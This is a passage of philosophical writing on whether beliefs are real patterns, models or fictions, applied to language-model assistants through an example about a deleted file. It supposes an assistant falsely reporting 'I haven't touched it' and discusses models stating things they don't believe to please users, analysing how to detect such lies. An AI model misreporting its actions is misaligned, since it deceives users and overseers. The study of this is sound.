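Two observers may also find different patterns in the same person. Suppose that Brown and Jones both predict Ella's behaviour well over many years, but attribute different beliefs and desires to her and sometimes disagree about what she will do. When one of them is right about something important, the other can count it as an exception. Dennett holds that there might then be no further fact about which beliefs were really hers. The indefiniteness that Godfrey-Smith describes arises because speakers have not chosen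 a construal, but this kind would remain however precise Brown and Jones were. Dennett argues only that such a case is possible, and accepts that in many cases one interpretation would eventually do better.

His criterion leaves it unclear how strong a realism he is defending. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. With a complicated enough code, someone could read a game of chess into the movements of a cloud, but the game would come entirely from the code. If a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern, there is better reason to say that the pattern belongs to the system.

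### A simplified report of a whole outlook

In *Mental fact and mental fiction* (2022), Crane and Farkas apply the idea of a model directly to belief reports. They distinguish conscious episodes, such as a sudden thought that the café may be closed, from standing states, which a person has even when asleep. They argue that standing beliefs and desires are not directly present to the mind, and that people posit them to explain thought and behaviour. On their view, a person has a Worldview, which is the totality of her dispositions to think, want and feel. Someone who attributes a belief to her is modelling this whole, usually in a greatly simplified form.

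For example, the woman may expect the café to be open on weekdays, have doubts about public holidays, and be more annoyed than surprised if she finds the door locked. The friend can explain one walk by saying "She believes it is open," which captures only part of this. Crane argues in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains* that several problems about propositional attitudes disappear if we treat the attitudes as models. One such problem may be how to count her beliefs about the café, which would be like counting the straight lines in a coastline.

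Crane and Farkas conclude that standing states are less real than conscious episodes. They see some similarities between belief reports and fiction but think the differences outweigh them. One obvious difference is that a novelist can decide what a character wants, whereas the friend may be wrong about the woman. It is not as clear that a belief is less real than a passing thought. If "her belief" refers to part of her Worldview, the belief is as real as the rest of her Worldview, and only the neat sentence the friend uses to describe it belongs to the model.

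### The inner world as a useful fiction

Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, also accepts that people's behaviour has real patterns, but he thinks people use a fiction to describe them. He retells Sellars's story so that Jones offers his neighbours a metaphor instead of a theory. Jones suggests treating memory as if it were a notebook in the head and desire as if it were a shopping list, and warns them that there are no such notebooks or lists.

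Toon relies on Kendall Walton's account of metaphor. Someone who calls George's money troubles a heavy burden pretends that George is carrying something. In doing so she makes a real claim, which is true if, say, he is overdrawn and lies awake worrying. Similarly, someone who says that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03 pretends that Tom has an inner note of the time. Her real claim is about how Tom behaves, and it is true if he hurries to the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" when people ask him, and false if he strolls to the waiting room. So although Toon denies that mental states are representations inside the head, he thinks it misleading to say that he denies their existence.

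Toon takes his comparison with science from Vaihinger, who also distinguished fictions that are merely false from those that make no sense. The idea of a frictionless surface is merely false. Vaihinger thought the idea of an atom with mass but no size was incoherent, though physicists found it indispensable. Toon puts the everyday idea of an inner representation in the same class as these atoms. He argues that it makes no sense if taken literally, because words and maps represent things through social conventions, and nothing inside the head is subject to such conventions. He allows that scientists may one day develop a coherent technical notion of inner representation, but doubts that the states it described would count as beliefs.

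This argument leaves out a step, because people often extend a word beyond the cases in which they learned it. Physicists took the idea of a wave from water and applied it to sound, and sound waves are not fictions. Jones said that inner speech involves no tongue and makes no sound, and he could have added that it follows no conventions. Toon would have to show that conventions are essential to representation in a way that water is not essential to waves.

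Ross, in *Mental Fictionalism*, objects that people can improve folk psychology but not the rules of make-believe. If children agree that a doll is asleep whenever its eyes are closed, they cannot discover that they were wrong, because their agreement makes it true in the game. People who wonder whether elephants feel sad can learn more about elephants and find that their idea of sadness was too crude. Toon could reply that some games exist to describe the objects used in them, and that players can improve these games for that purpose. Ross thinks Toon would then have to say what pretending helps people understand better. She prefers to treat mental states as real patterns at a higher level of abstraction than the brain's chemistry, so that parents can care for their children both out of love and because of chemical reactions.

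Demeter, Kocsis and Pete (2024), in *The land of make-believe*, doubt that people speak metaphorically when they talk about beliefs. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, a child may ask how a town fits on a boot, and the speaker can explain that she did not mean it literally. Demeter and colleagues cannot think of a similar misunderstanding about Mark's belief that the No. 73 bus goes to Oxford Street. This is not a problem for the model view, because people can speak literally when they compare something to a model. A chemist speaks literally when he says that carbon dioxide in a ten-litre tank behaves almost like an ideal gas, and so does a friend who says that a woman resembles the agent in his model.

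### Whether ordinary speakers are realists

Krzysztof Posłajko argues in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) that beliefs are not real, although he does not want people to give up folk psychology. According to Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, he rejects Dennett's view that beliefs are real patterns because he thinks ordinary speakers take beliefs to be concrete causes of behaviour, which would mean that they are not talking about patterns.

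Komorowska-Mach agrees with Posłajko that there are no beliefs of this concrete kind, but she doubts that ordinary speakers ever thought there were. In her view, people first understand one another as wholes, without dividing a mind into separate states, and infants do this before they can speak. To tell others what they have understood, people have to put it into sentences, and using a noun such as "belief" makes them seem to be naming an object. But "marathon" is also a noun, and nobody thinks a marathon is an object. People also say that branches break because it is windy without supposing that windiness is an extra thing. She thinks realism about beliefs came from philosophers, when they turned everyday talk into a theory.

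Komorowska-Mach's weather example suggests more realism than she intends. Wind is moving air, which is real and breaks branches, even though nobody can pick it up or count the winds in a storm. If belief is like wind, then beliefs exist and are spread out. In that case Komorowska-Mach and Dennett hardly differ about what exists, and Posłajko differs from them mainly about what the word "belief" requires. What the word requires is partly an empirical question. Komorowska-Mach cites work on communities whose languages have no words for belief or desire but whose members deal with one another well. This work shows that people can get by without the words, but it doesn't show what people who use them mean.

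She also uses her account to answer the argument that beliefs must be real because folk psychology predicts so well. She attributes this success mostly to the understanding that comes before language, and little of it to the division into beliefs and desires. The food truck experiments are evidence against this, because formulas that kept beliefs and desires separate predicted people's judgements best overall.

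### Idealizations that describe nothing

Michael Kirchhoff, an Australian philosopher of cognitive science, asks a similar question about scientific models of the mind. Summarizing his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he writes that these models use "idealized terms that have no counterpart in reality". He is writing about representation and computation in the brain, not everyday belief. In Rorotoko's feature on the book, also titled *The Idealized Mind*, he gives the example of a spike train. Scientists record a neuron's electrical pulses over many trials and average them. Some researchers say that the neuron sends this signal to other neurons, but only the scientists ever receive an average over trials.

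A fictionalist might welcome this, since it seems to show that useful falsehoods are everywhere in science. But Kirchhoff denies that idealizations are useful because they are false. In *Author’s Reply to Zoe Drayson*, he discusses the assumption, familiar from the one-locus model, that a population is infinitely large. In a finite population the share of a gene variant changes by chance, even without natural selection. If half of the copies of a gene are of type A, the share in the next generation typically differs from a half by about

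√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2N)

where N is the number of organisms. That is 5 percentage points for 50 organisms, half a point for 5,000, and zero for an infinite population. Kirchhoff says that biologists use infinity as a mathematical tool for removing chance, and that they are not describing any population as infinite. The assumption is therefore neither true nor false of real populations. If he is right, Toon cannot defend the inner world as one more falsehood that happens to be useful. He would have to show what talk of an inner world does for people, as Kirchhoff does for infinity.

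Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, replies that Kirchhoff's problem does not arise. She says that models are accurate or inaccurate, while theories are true or false, and that a theory can be true even if most of its models are inaccurate. She also asks how anyone could use a model to reason about a population if the model did not represent it. The figures above support her. A biologist who finds a shift of 5 points among 5,000 organisms should suspect selection, but among 50 the shift could easily be due to chance. To decide whether to rely on the infinite model, the biologist has to consider how much her population differs from it.

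Drayson thinks Kirchhoff's view amounts to a kind of fictionalism, although Kirchhoff wants to defend scientific realism. Kirchhoff answers that only the idealized parts of a model lack truth values, and that the other parts may well represent something. This doesn't settle whether belief is one of the idealized parts. Even his spike train may have a real counterpart, because it summarizes pulses that did occur and is therefore more like a centre of gravity than a frictionless plane.

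### Whether a cause must exist

When the friend says that the woman went to the café because she believed it was open, he seems to be naming a cause, and something that does not exist cannot cause anything. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that belief has no counterpart. If a commentator says that a puck slid the length of the rink because there was no friction, the explanation is strictly false, but it is close to the true one, which is that there was very little friction. If nothing in the woman were like a belief, the friend's explanation would also be false, and there would be no similar but true explanation about belief to replace it.

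However, causal explanations can cite a summary. A bus tips over on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high. The centre of gravity did not push the bus, but the bus would have stayed upright if the driver had moved the luggage from the roof to the hold. Dennett defends belief in a similar way. A sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning matters more than its colour or lettering. The obvious explanation is that more people in New York come to believe that lunch is free. For Dennett, anyone who finds such a predictive pattern, and can test it by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes, has found a causal power.

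The friend could test his explanation. If he tells the woman that the café is closed and she stays at home, then what she believes makes a difference to whether she goes. The same kind of test could support Carruthers's claim about habit. If the man in the kitchen still reaches for the coffee grinder on a morning when he wants tea, a desire for coffee is probably not what moves him. Egan would want more evidence, since she takes beliefs to be inner causes and the remote-controlled robot might pass the test without having such causes. So causal explanation is a reason not to treat belief like a frictionless plane, but it does not settle whether belief is more like a molecule or a centre of gravity.

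Toon wants everyday explanations to be genuinely causal even though they describe no inner causes. He also thinks that people cannot replace the metaphors in these explanations with literal descriptions. Demeter and colleagues argue that the two positions are incompatible. If rules connect a metaphor with facts about behaviour, someone could in principle state those facts, and the metaphor is only shorthand for them. If there are no such rules, as with a line of poetry, the speaker cannot pick out a cause.

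Toon has a partial answer, because people can track things reliably without being able to say how. Most people can recognize a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. Demeter and colleagues think that people must have the rules in their heads, and that theorists could state them with enough effort, as linguists do with grammar. Even then, the stated rules might be far too long to replace "He believes the train leaves at 12.03". But Demeter and colleagues are right that if belief talk does track causes, it is hard to see what the pretence adds.

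They point instead to a different fictionalism, in which people talk about beliefs to express feelings about someone and to influence how others feel, not to find causes. This avoids Toon's problem but makes it hard to explain why such talk helps people make predictions. For example, colleagues can often use what a coworker thinks a meeting is about to predict that she will be angry there.

### Whether the view undermines itself

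A model represents something only because people use it to do so, and using a model seems to require beliefs and purposes. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised a similar problem for Dennett. If what Mike thinks depends on how Ike interprets him, they asked, "whence comes the content of Ike's attitude?" Critics of mental fictionalism call their version of the problem cognitive collapse. Toon says people treat the inner world as a fiction, but doing so seems to require imagining it, and imagining is a mental state.

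Toon could answer that imagining exists too, as a pattern in behaviour. He thinks this is correct but not enough. On his account, when we say that someone imagines something, we describe her by means of a pretence. If he then explained pretence as a kind of imagining, his account of imagining would be circular.

Toon's solution is to treat pretence as a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. An actor playing the inspector in J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* may be thinking about his weekend plans, but he is still pretending to be the inspector, whatever he is imagining. Toon explains language in the same way. In a community whose members copy one another and punish those who don't, a right way to use a tool, such as a screwdriver, can develop. Sounds and marks can acquire right and wrong uses in the same way, and these uses give them meaning. People can then have language,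 games and plays before anyone thinks of describing a mind.

The example of the actor shows that someone can pretend without imagining anything at that moment, but theatre might not be possible if nobody ever understood that a play was a play. Toon admits that he has no theory of meaning or of pretence, but says this makes fictionalism incomplete, not incoherent. That is a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but his defence then depends largely on an account of social norms that he only sketches.

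Maibom and Godfrey-Smith do not need Toon's answer, because they do not say that beliefs are unreal. They describe how people attribute beliefs, and people who do this can have beliefs themselves. A regress would arise only if having a belief consisted in being interpreted by someone, since the interpreter would then need an interpreter too. Neither holds this, and Dennett's criterion does not require it. Just as the dots form bars whether or not anyone looks at them, the woman can believe the café is open when nobody is interpreting her.

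The model view does not explain how anything comes to represent anything else. Anyone who has a construal takes a model to represent something, and so is already in a state with content. Godfrey-Smith could account for the friend's construal by applying the belief-desire model to the friend as well, and saying that he acts like someone who thinks the woman has a certain inner state. This is no more contradictory than describing English grammar in English, but explaining representation itself would take a further theory, such as Toon's appeal to social norms.

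## What it means to apply the belief-desire model to an AI system

People might say that a man thinks the election will be close, that his dog thinks there is a squirrel in the tree, and that his political party wants an early vote. Godfrey-Smith holds that they use the same model in all three cases but usually construe it differently in each. He did not discuss AI systems, so applying his view to them is an inference, and the philosophers who write about AI belief do not use his terms.

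A language model is a large neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it first to predict existing text and then to give answers that raters prefer. A chatbot or coding assistant writes by choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the text, and running the network again.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding assistant to tidy her data folder, and it deletes a file called prices.csv. Her computer confirms the deletion, and the confirmation is added to the text that the assistant's neural network processes. Her brother, who is watching, says, "The assistant believes the file was deleted." Whether he is right depends on his target, meaning the thing he is describing, and on his construal, meaning how closely he takes the belief-desire model to fit that thing. The target is seldom in doubt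 when people describe neighbours or dogs, but "the assistant" could refer to several things.

### The network, the conversation and the character

The brother might mean the trained network. Its developers fixed its weights before his sister created prices.csv, and the same network may be answering thousands of other people at that moment. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a network would store lasting beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in its weights, and passing judgements in its activity. The weights contain nothing about this file, so the brother's sentence would be false if he meant the network alone.

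He might instead mean this one conversation, the network working on the text that has built up since his sister's first request, which includes a record of the deletion. If she opens a second window and asks about prices.csv there, she is dealing with a different target, which has no such record. Chalmers defends a similar answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or the hardware that runs it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks it is unproductive to ask where this entity physically is. That may be true of the choice between one machine in a data centre and another, but whether the brother's sentence can be true at all depends on whether he means the network or the conversation.

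A third possibility is the character that the text presents. Developers train the network to write as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as a pirate or a villain. Murray Shanahan and his co-authors proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role, which lets people describe the character in ordinary psychological words without crediting the network with a human mind. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing a guessing game says that it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because nothing in the conversation had settled which object the character had in mind.

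In the prices.csv example, we would normally attribute the same beliefs whether we applied the model to the character or to the conversation. The beliefs would differ if the shop owner asked the assistant to play a forgetful clerk. The clerk believes the file is still in the folder, but the assistant needs the information that it is gone to write the clerk's mistakes convincingly.

Simon Goldstein, commenting on a post by the blogger pauldfr, suspects that much talk of role play comes from trying to find one set of beliefs for a whole model. He and Harvey Lederman count each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would explain why an assistant that wants to win at chess in one conversation shows no interest in chess in another, but not why the answer in the guessing game varies within a single conversation.

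### Predicting the next step and explaining the last one

The shop owner now asks for a chart of her prices. Her brother predicts that the assistant will look for a backup, because it wants to produce the chart and believes that prices.csv is gone. His prediction requires only a weak construal, on which the assistant behaves like someone with that belief. The best evidence for this is a record of successful predictions in similar sessions. He should also check that no simpler rule predicts the behavior as well. For example, the rule "it repeats whatever the text last said about the file" would predict the assistant's answer if she asked whether the file existed, but not its search for a backup.

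Suppose the assistant does copy an old version of the file from a backup, and she asks why. "Because it believed the file was deleted" is a stronger claim than the prediction, because it implies that the assistant would have acted differently without that belief. Engineers can test this more directly than anyone can test an explanation of a walk to a café. They can restart the conversation just after the delete command, sometimes with the confirmation and sometimes with a message that the deletion failed, keeping everything else the same. If the assistant turned to the backup in 46 of 50 runs after the confirmation and in 3 of 50 after the failure message, that would support the explanation for someone who construes a belief as a pattern in the assistant's behaviour in a conversation.

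The brother needs further evidence if he means that a state inside the network represented the file as deleted. Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence that theories of mental content rely on. One is information, meaning that the state occurs when the file is gone and not otherwise. The other is use, meaning that the state leads to behaviour that suits a missing file. Researchers look for information by training a second program, called a probe, to read a fact off the network's activity. They test use by altering that activity and observing what the network does, as they have done with a network trained on the board game Othello. Even a state that passed both tests might represent the shop owner's belief about the file rather than the file itself, because predicting human writing often requires keeping track of what people believe. Researchers could rule this out by including cases in which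 her belief is false.

A sceptic may reply that the assistant only predicted the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that human behaviour can also be explained at a lower level, in terms of nerve cells, and that most people do not think this competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs. They add that "it predicts the next word" fits any output. It would have been just as true if the assistant had ignored the backup, whereas the brother's explanation would then have been hard to defend. They allow that some explanations do compete. If a chatbot reports a feeling, its training on human reports of feelings may fully explain the report, with no need to suppose that it feels anything.

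### Why lying needs a belief that can differ from the words

The shop owner asks whether prices.csv is still in the folder, and the assistant answers, "Yes, I haven't touched it." The answer is false, but lying means saying something you believe to be false, usually in order to deceive. To call the answer a lie, the brother must attribute to the assistant a belief that differs from what it said. If he always attributes whatever the assistant last said, he has to conclude that it now believes the file is there and made an honest mistake. By that rule, no assistant could ever lie. So he needs a construal on which beliefs do more than produce statements, and he needs evidence that doesn't come from the statement he is judging.

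What the assistant does with the file is one source of such evidence:

| Behaviour in the same conversation | Likely reading of "Yes, I haven't touched it" |
|---|---|
| It restores a backup without trying to open prices.csv | It may have lied |
| It tries to open prices.csv and gets an error | It made a mistake |
| It does one in some reruns and the other in others | It had no settled belief and made up an answer |

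Written notes are another source of evidence about what a system believes. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss systems in which a program stores a language model's observations and plans as sentences and feeds the relevant ones back to the model when it has to act. They think the best candidate for a belief in such a system is a stored sentence. If the assistant had written "prices.csv deleted" in its notes and then relied on that note, the brother would have good evidence that it did not believe its own answer.

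However, an assistant can act on something without believing it. The shop owner might have said, "Plan as though prices.csv were gone," to find out how well her shop would cope. The assistant would then look for backups and could still say truthfully that the file was there. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, call this "acceptance", a term they take from Michael Bratman. They doubt that current probes can tell acceptance from belief, since both guide behaviour and both have to fit with the agent's other commitments. They say philosophers tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the practical stakes. Someone who believes prices.csv is gone should change her mind when she sees it in the folder listing, but someone who merely accepts that it is gone can carry on with the exercise.

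For a statement to be a lie, the same target must also both make the statement and believe otherwise. An actor who announces a death on stage is not lying to the audience. Likewise, the forgetful clerk does not lie about prices.csv, although the conversation contains the information that the file is gone. But if the shop owner never asked for a performance and relies on the answer, the character she is dealing with is a helpful assistant, and that character may have lied to her. The answer is no less misleading if the network was only playing a part.

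The possibility of lying also affects how people should interpret inconsistent answers. A slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider potentially the most serious threat to the claim that AI systems have beliefs. One reply they suggest is that a model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it often says things it doesn't believe. This is possible, but without independent evidence of the beliefs, it could explain away any inconsistency. The reply becomes worth testing once someone can say what the model believes and where that belief should show up apart from its answers.

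### Who is to blame

Suppose there was no backup, and the shop lost a week's sales. If the owner holds the assistant's maker responsible, the main questions are about the company, such as whether it knew how often its assistants delete files they should keep and how often they misreport it. Here "the assistant believed the file was deleted" helps to classify the failure. An assistant that missed the confirmation needs a different repair from one that registered it and reported the opposite, and a company that had seen the second problem before should have warned its customers. The same reruns and records that support an explanation are enough to classify the failure, and nobody has to decide whether the assistant can deserve blame.

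Blaming the assistant itself requires much more. It would have to be able to act for reasons and respond to criticism, and it would have to be the same thing that deleted the file. If the owner complains in a new conversation, she is blaming something that has done nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three features of current agents that cast doubt on whether they have beliefs and desires, and these also count against blaming them. The agents' goals come from the user's instructions, each session starts without memories, and, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues, training gives them tendencies that shift with the prompt instead of an ability to deliberate about norms. Products that carry notes from one session to the next weaken only the point about memory.

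Victoria McGeer's idea that talk of beliefs partly regulates people suggests a less demanding reason to hold an assistant to what it says. Friedman and Duede think this could be worthwhile, provided that AI systems come to take part in the relevant practices. Showing that they do would require evidence that correcting them changes their later behavior, beyond prompting an apology.

Godfrey-Smith suggested that people tend to adopt strong construals when they assign responsibility. This tendency could help a company deflect some of the blame it deserves for a loss caused by its AI assistant. The company's lawyer might persuade a court that the assistant knew what it was doing, even if the only evidence is that the assistant's behaviour was easy to predict.

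### How much a belief requires

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, partly because they disagree about whether a model's internal states matter. Goldstein and Levinstein require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. For the first requirement, they take five conditions from theories of representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what it does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as training. They argue that language models meet all five, but are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents break a large task into parts, write a plan, follow it and try again when something fails, as one would expect of an agent with beliefs and intentions. But their behaviour shifts and their goals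 are borrowed, which leaves the question open.

In his comment on the blog, Goldstein describes objective interpretationism, a view he defends with Lederman that drops the requirement about what is inside the system. On this view, something has beliefs exactly when the theory that best explains its behaviour includes them. Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which count as real because the best account of the geological evidence needs them. pauldfr replies that geologists infer that plates exist as units with causal powers, which makes them more than a convenient way of talking. The comparison supports Goldstein and Lederman better if explaining behaviour includes saying what would change it, because the reruns could then show that the assistant's belief makes a difference. But a centre of gravity would be a closer comparison, because plates have edges that geologists can map,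 and interpretationists don't expect to find anything like that inside a believer.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes a case that interpretationism might explain, in which a language model makes up a name for something new and goes on using it. The name's meaning is harder to explain if the model is like a photocopier, whose words have meaning only because human authors gave it to them, since no human author used that name for that thing. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can give the name a meaning as a person would.

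Grzankowski and colleagues divide mental states into undemanding ones, such as belief, desire and knowledge, and demanding ones, such as conscious experience. They do not try to settle which theory of belief is true, but they think that if a plausible theory sets undemanding conditions for belief and a language model meets them, people may say that the model has beliefs, as long as they make clear that they mean it in that undemanding sense. They also give some weight to how people ordinarily talk. Botanists corrected the common idea that kelp is a plant, but they still relied on ordinary use of the word "plant" to decide roughly which organisms they were trying to define. The analogy is weaker for AI, because people disagree much more about whether chatbots have beliefs than they ever did about whether oaks are plants.

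Chalmers is more willing to change the categories. In his 2025 paper he argues that it is not enough to know which concepts are active in a network. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be part of "kill humans" or of "don't kill humans", and a network that represents a war might expect it or be trying to start it. He therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would list an AI system's attitudes as they arise. In the shop, a log might read:

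- Judgement: prices.csv was deleted.
- Goal: produce a chart of the prices.
- Judgement (80 per cent): there is a backup.
- Action: search the backup folder.

A log of an AI system's attitudes can never be complete, because anyone who believes that a file was deleted also believes, in a sense, every statement of the form "the file was deleted or X." Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes, and he expects that "belief" and "desire" may have to be replaced by more precise terms. Much of this resembles Godfrey-Smith's account of cognitive scientists, who keep what they can use from the everyday model and change the rest.

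For other purposes, Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that the file was deleted if people can interpret it as believing this on the basis of its behaviour, whether or not it really does. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the prefix marks a weak construal. The brother does not strictly need the prefix, since for Godfrey-Smith the word "believes" has no fixed construal, but it could prevent a misunderstanding.

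Friedman and Duede think research on AI belief should have started with the behavior of whole systems. They borrow an example from neuroscientists who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Scientists need to observe birds flying before they can ask what feathers contribute. Similarly, researchers should study what a language model does as they vary its training and instructions, the user's requests, the tools it can use and the earlier text it receives. They should also prefer severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. The brother's prediction about the backup is not a severe test of belief, because a system that merely reacted to the word "deleted" might pass. In a better test, the system would have to learn of the loss without that word, for example from a list of the folder's contents that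 no longer includes prices.csv.

This criticism applies most directly to Goldstein and Levinstein's hope that perfect access to a network's workings will make it easier to tell whether it has beliefs. Researchers can record every number in the network, but they still need to know which behaviour those numbers should help to explain. Behaviour alone, however, may not distinguish an assistant that represents the file as deleted from one that has learned a large collection of shortcuts. Someone who holds a strong construal therefore needs evidence about both the network's workings and its behaviour, though behaviour is usually enough for prediction.

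### Which disputes go away

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) presents an invented exchange. A speaker mentions a language model's beliefs, and someone in the audience objects that models are "just patterns of activation". The speaker offers to call them subjective distributions instead, but the objector replies that "subjective" implies a person who experiences something. Another listener then asks whether the speaker just means a probability distribution, as in decision theory.

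If the speaker says yes, there is probably nothing left to argue about, because the speaker was using belief by degrees with a weak construal and the objector was denying a much stronger claim. The same is true if the brother means that the assistant will look for a backup and a sceptic denies that it is conscious of the missing file. Other disputes end when people say which target they are describing. Someone who says that the chatbot had chosen an object in the guessing game may be talking about the character, while someone who says that it had not may be talking about the conversation.

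Congdon objects to this kind of compromise. He accepts that "quasi-belief" can be a useful term but thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. On Godfrey-Smith's view, there may be no single fact that settles this, because "actual belief" can stand for several stronger claims, and some might be true of a system while others are not. But Congdon is right that setting those claims aside leaves open whether they are true.

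Two people can agree on the target and the construal and still disagree about whether the assistant believes that prices.csv is gone. Suppose both take the claim to mean that this conversation has an inner state that carries the information that the file is gone and guides whatever the assistant does about it. One of them is wrong, and only experiments can show which. Whether the assistant believes or merely accepts that the file is gone is also a real question, even though it would search for a backup either way.

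The choice of construal also cannot settle questions of moral status. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe simulated villagers, each run by a language model. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited its neighbours and asked them what they would like to do there. On some theories of wellbeing, a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. If the villager really desired a party, it might have been worse off if nobody had come. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, without claiming to have proved it, that such systems have desires on most leading theories of desire, and that they need not be conscious for things to go well or badly for them. Others hold that to desire something is partly to be disposed to enjoy it, in which case a system that cannot feel pleasure has no desires.

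The villager's neighbours can predict that it will send invitations without taking a position on any of this. People who agree about everything the villager does, and about every state inside it, can still disagree about whether an unconscious desire matters morally. The belief-desire model was never meant for settling that question, which is about value.

### Whether flexible construals make belief too cheap

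If a user may weaken a construal without limit, it seems that anything can have beliefs. On a weak enough construal, a thermostat set to 70 degrees believes that the room is at 60 and wants it warmer. Chalmers accepts that the thermostat has representations and goals in a general sense, though perhaps not beliefs in the ordinary sense. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires. If an assistant has beliefs only in the sense that a thermostat does, the brother has told his sister almost nothing by attributing beliefs to it.

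Grzankowski and colleagues face a similar objection. If "belief" just means whatever meets certain lean conditions, then any system that meets them trivially has beliefs. They reply that the conditions are not arbitrary. Their example comes from Jerry Fodor, who defines a belief as an inner state that has content and plays the causal role that common sense gives to belief. They call such a state an "F-belief" and hold that it is a real kind of mental state, even if human beliefs involve more. This answers the objection for F-beliefs. A thermostat probably lacks them, because its temperature reading can only switch the heating on or off. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to use a weaker notion of belief than Fodor's.

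The model view's best answer is that an attribution on a weak construal needs little evidence because it claims very little. The brother can make his claim stronger, but then he needs matching evidence from reruns, notes or the network's activity. Even the weakest claim has to be useful. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, Dennett's condition is that treating something as a believer must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. Talk of belief adds nothing in the case of a thermostat, because "It heats the room when the temperature is below the setting" covers everything it does.

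The assistant is different because one belief can combine with many goals. If the shop owner wants a chart, it looks for a backup. If she wants a list of her data, it leaves out prices.csv, and if she wants to send the file to a supplier, it warns her that it can't. An observer who separates 20 beliefs from 20 goals has to keep track of 40 things, plus a general idea of how beliefs and goals produce action. Without that separation, the observer might need a rule for each of the 400 combinations. If the assistant's behaviour did not fit its supposed beliefs and goals, the observer would have to list so many exceptions that there would be no less to keep track of, and the brother would have no reason to speak of beliefs.

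This answer works only if people keep track of what they have claimed. Godfrey-Smith emphasizes that people often talk about beliefs without settling on a construal, which is harmless when everyone knows roughly what a neighbour or a dog is like. People have much less experience with language models, and a customer who reads that an assistant "knows" her files may assume much more than its maker can support. She can ask what the assistant would do differently if it didn't know them, and the maker should be able to tell her.

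## Experiments on how well belief talk fits language models

On the weakest interpretation, saying that an AI system believes something means only that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. Researchers can test this by inferring a belief from some of a language model's answers and checking how well that belief predicts the others.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this test on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The language models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether people in one condition of a social science experiment would score higher than people in another. Each case came with 16 separate questions, three about how likely the outcome was and 13 that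 called for a yes-or-no decision.

Twelve of the decisions each had three wordings that call for the same choice from anyone who simply weighs gains against losses. For example, one wording might be an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Another might be a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and the third might be a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet breaks even at 20 per cent, where one win of 4 points offsets four losses of 1 point.

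Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, which they interpret as a degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For each yes-or-no question,

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b × ln[z / (1 − z)]

where a and b depend on the question but not on the case, and b is positive. On this assumption a language model becomes more likely to say yes as z rises, and only a difference in z can explain why it tends to treat two patients differently.

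After fixing a and b from some of the cases, they estimated z in new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable language models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also remained accurate for wordings and domains not used in the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them. For the best language models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

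Weaker language models were much harder to predict, and wording affected them more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. For single decisions about yes-or-no matters, the results support the belief-desire model with degrees of belief, on a weak construal. They do not show whether anything inside the network corresponds to z.

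### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

A system's stated probabilities could predict its decisions well and still leave out something that affects those decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for such omissions in four medical tasks. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis.

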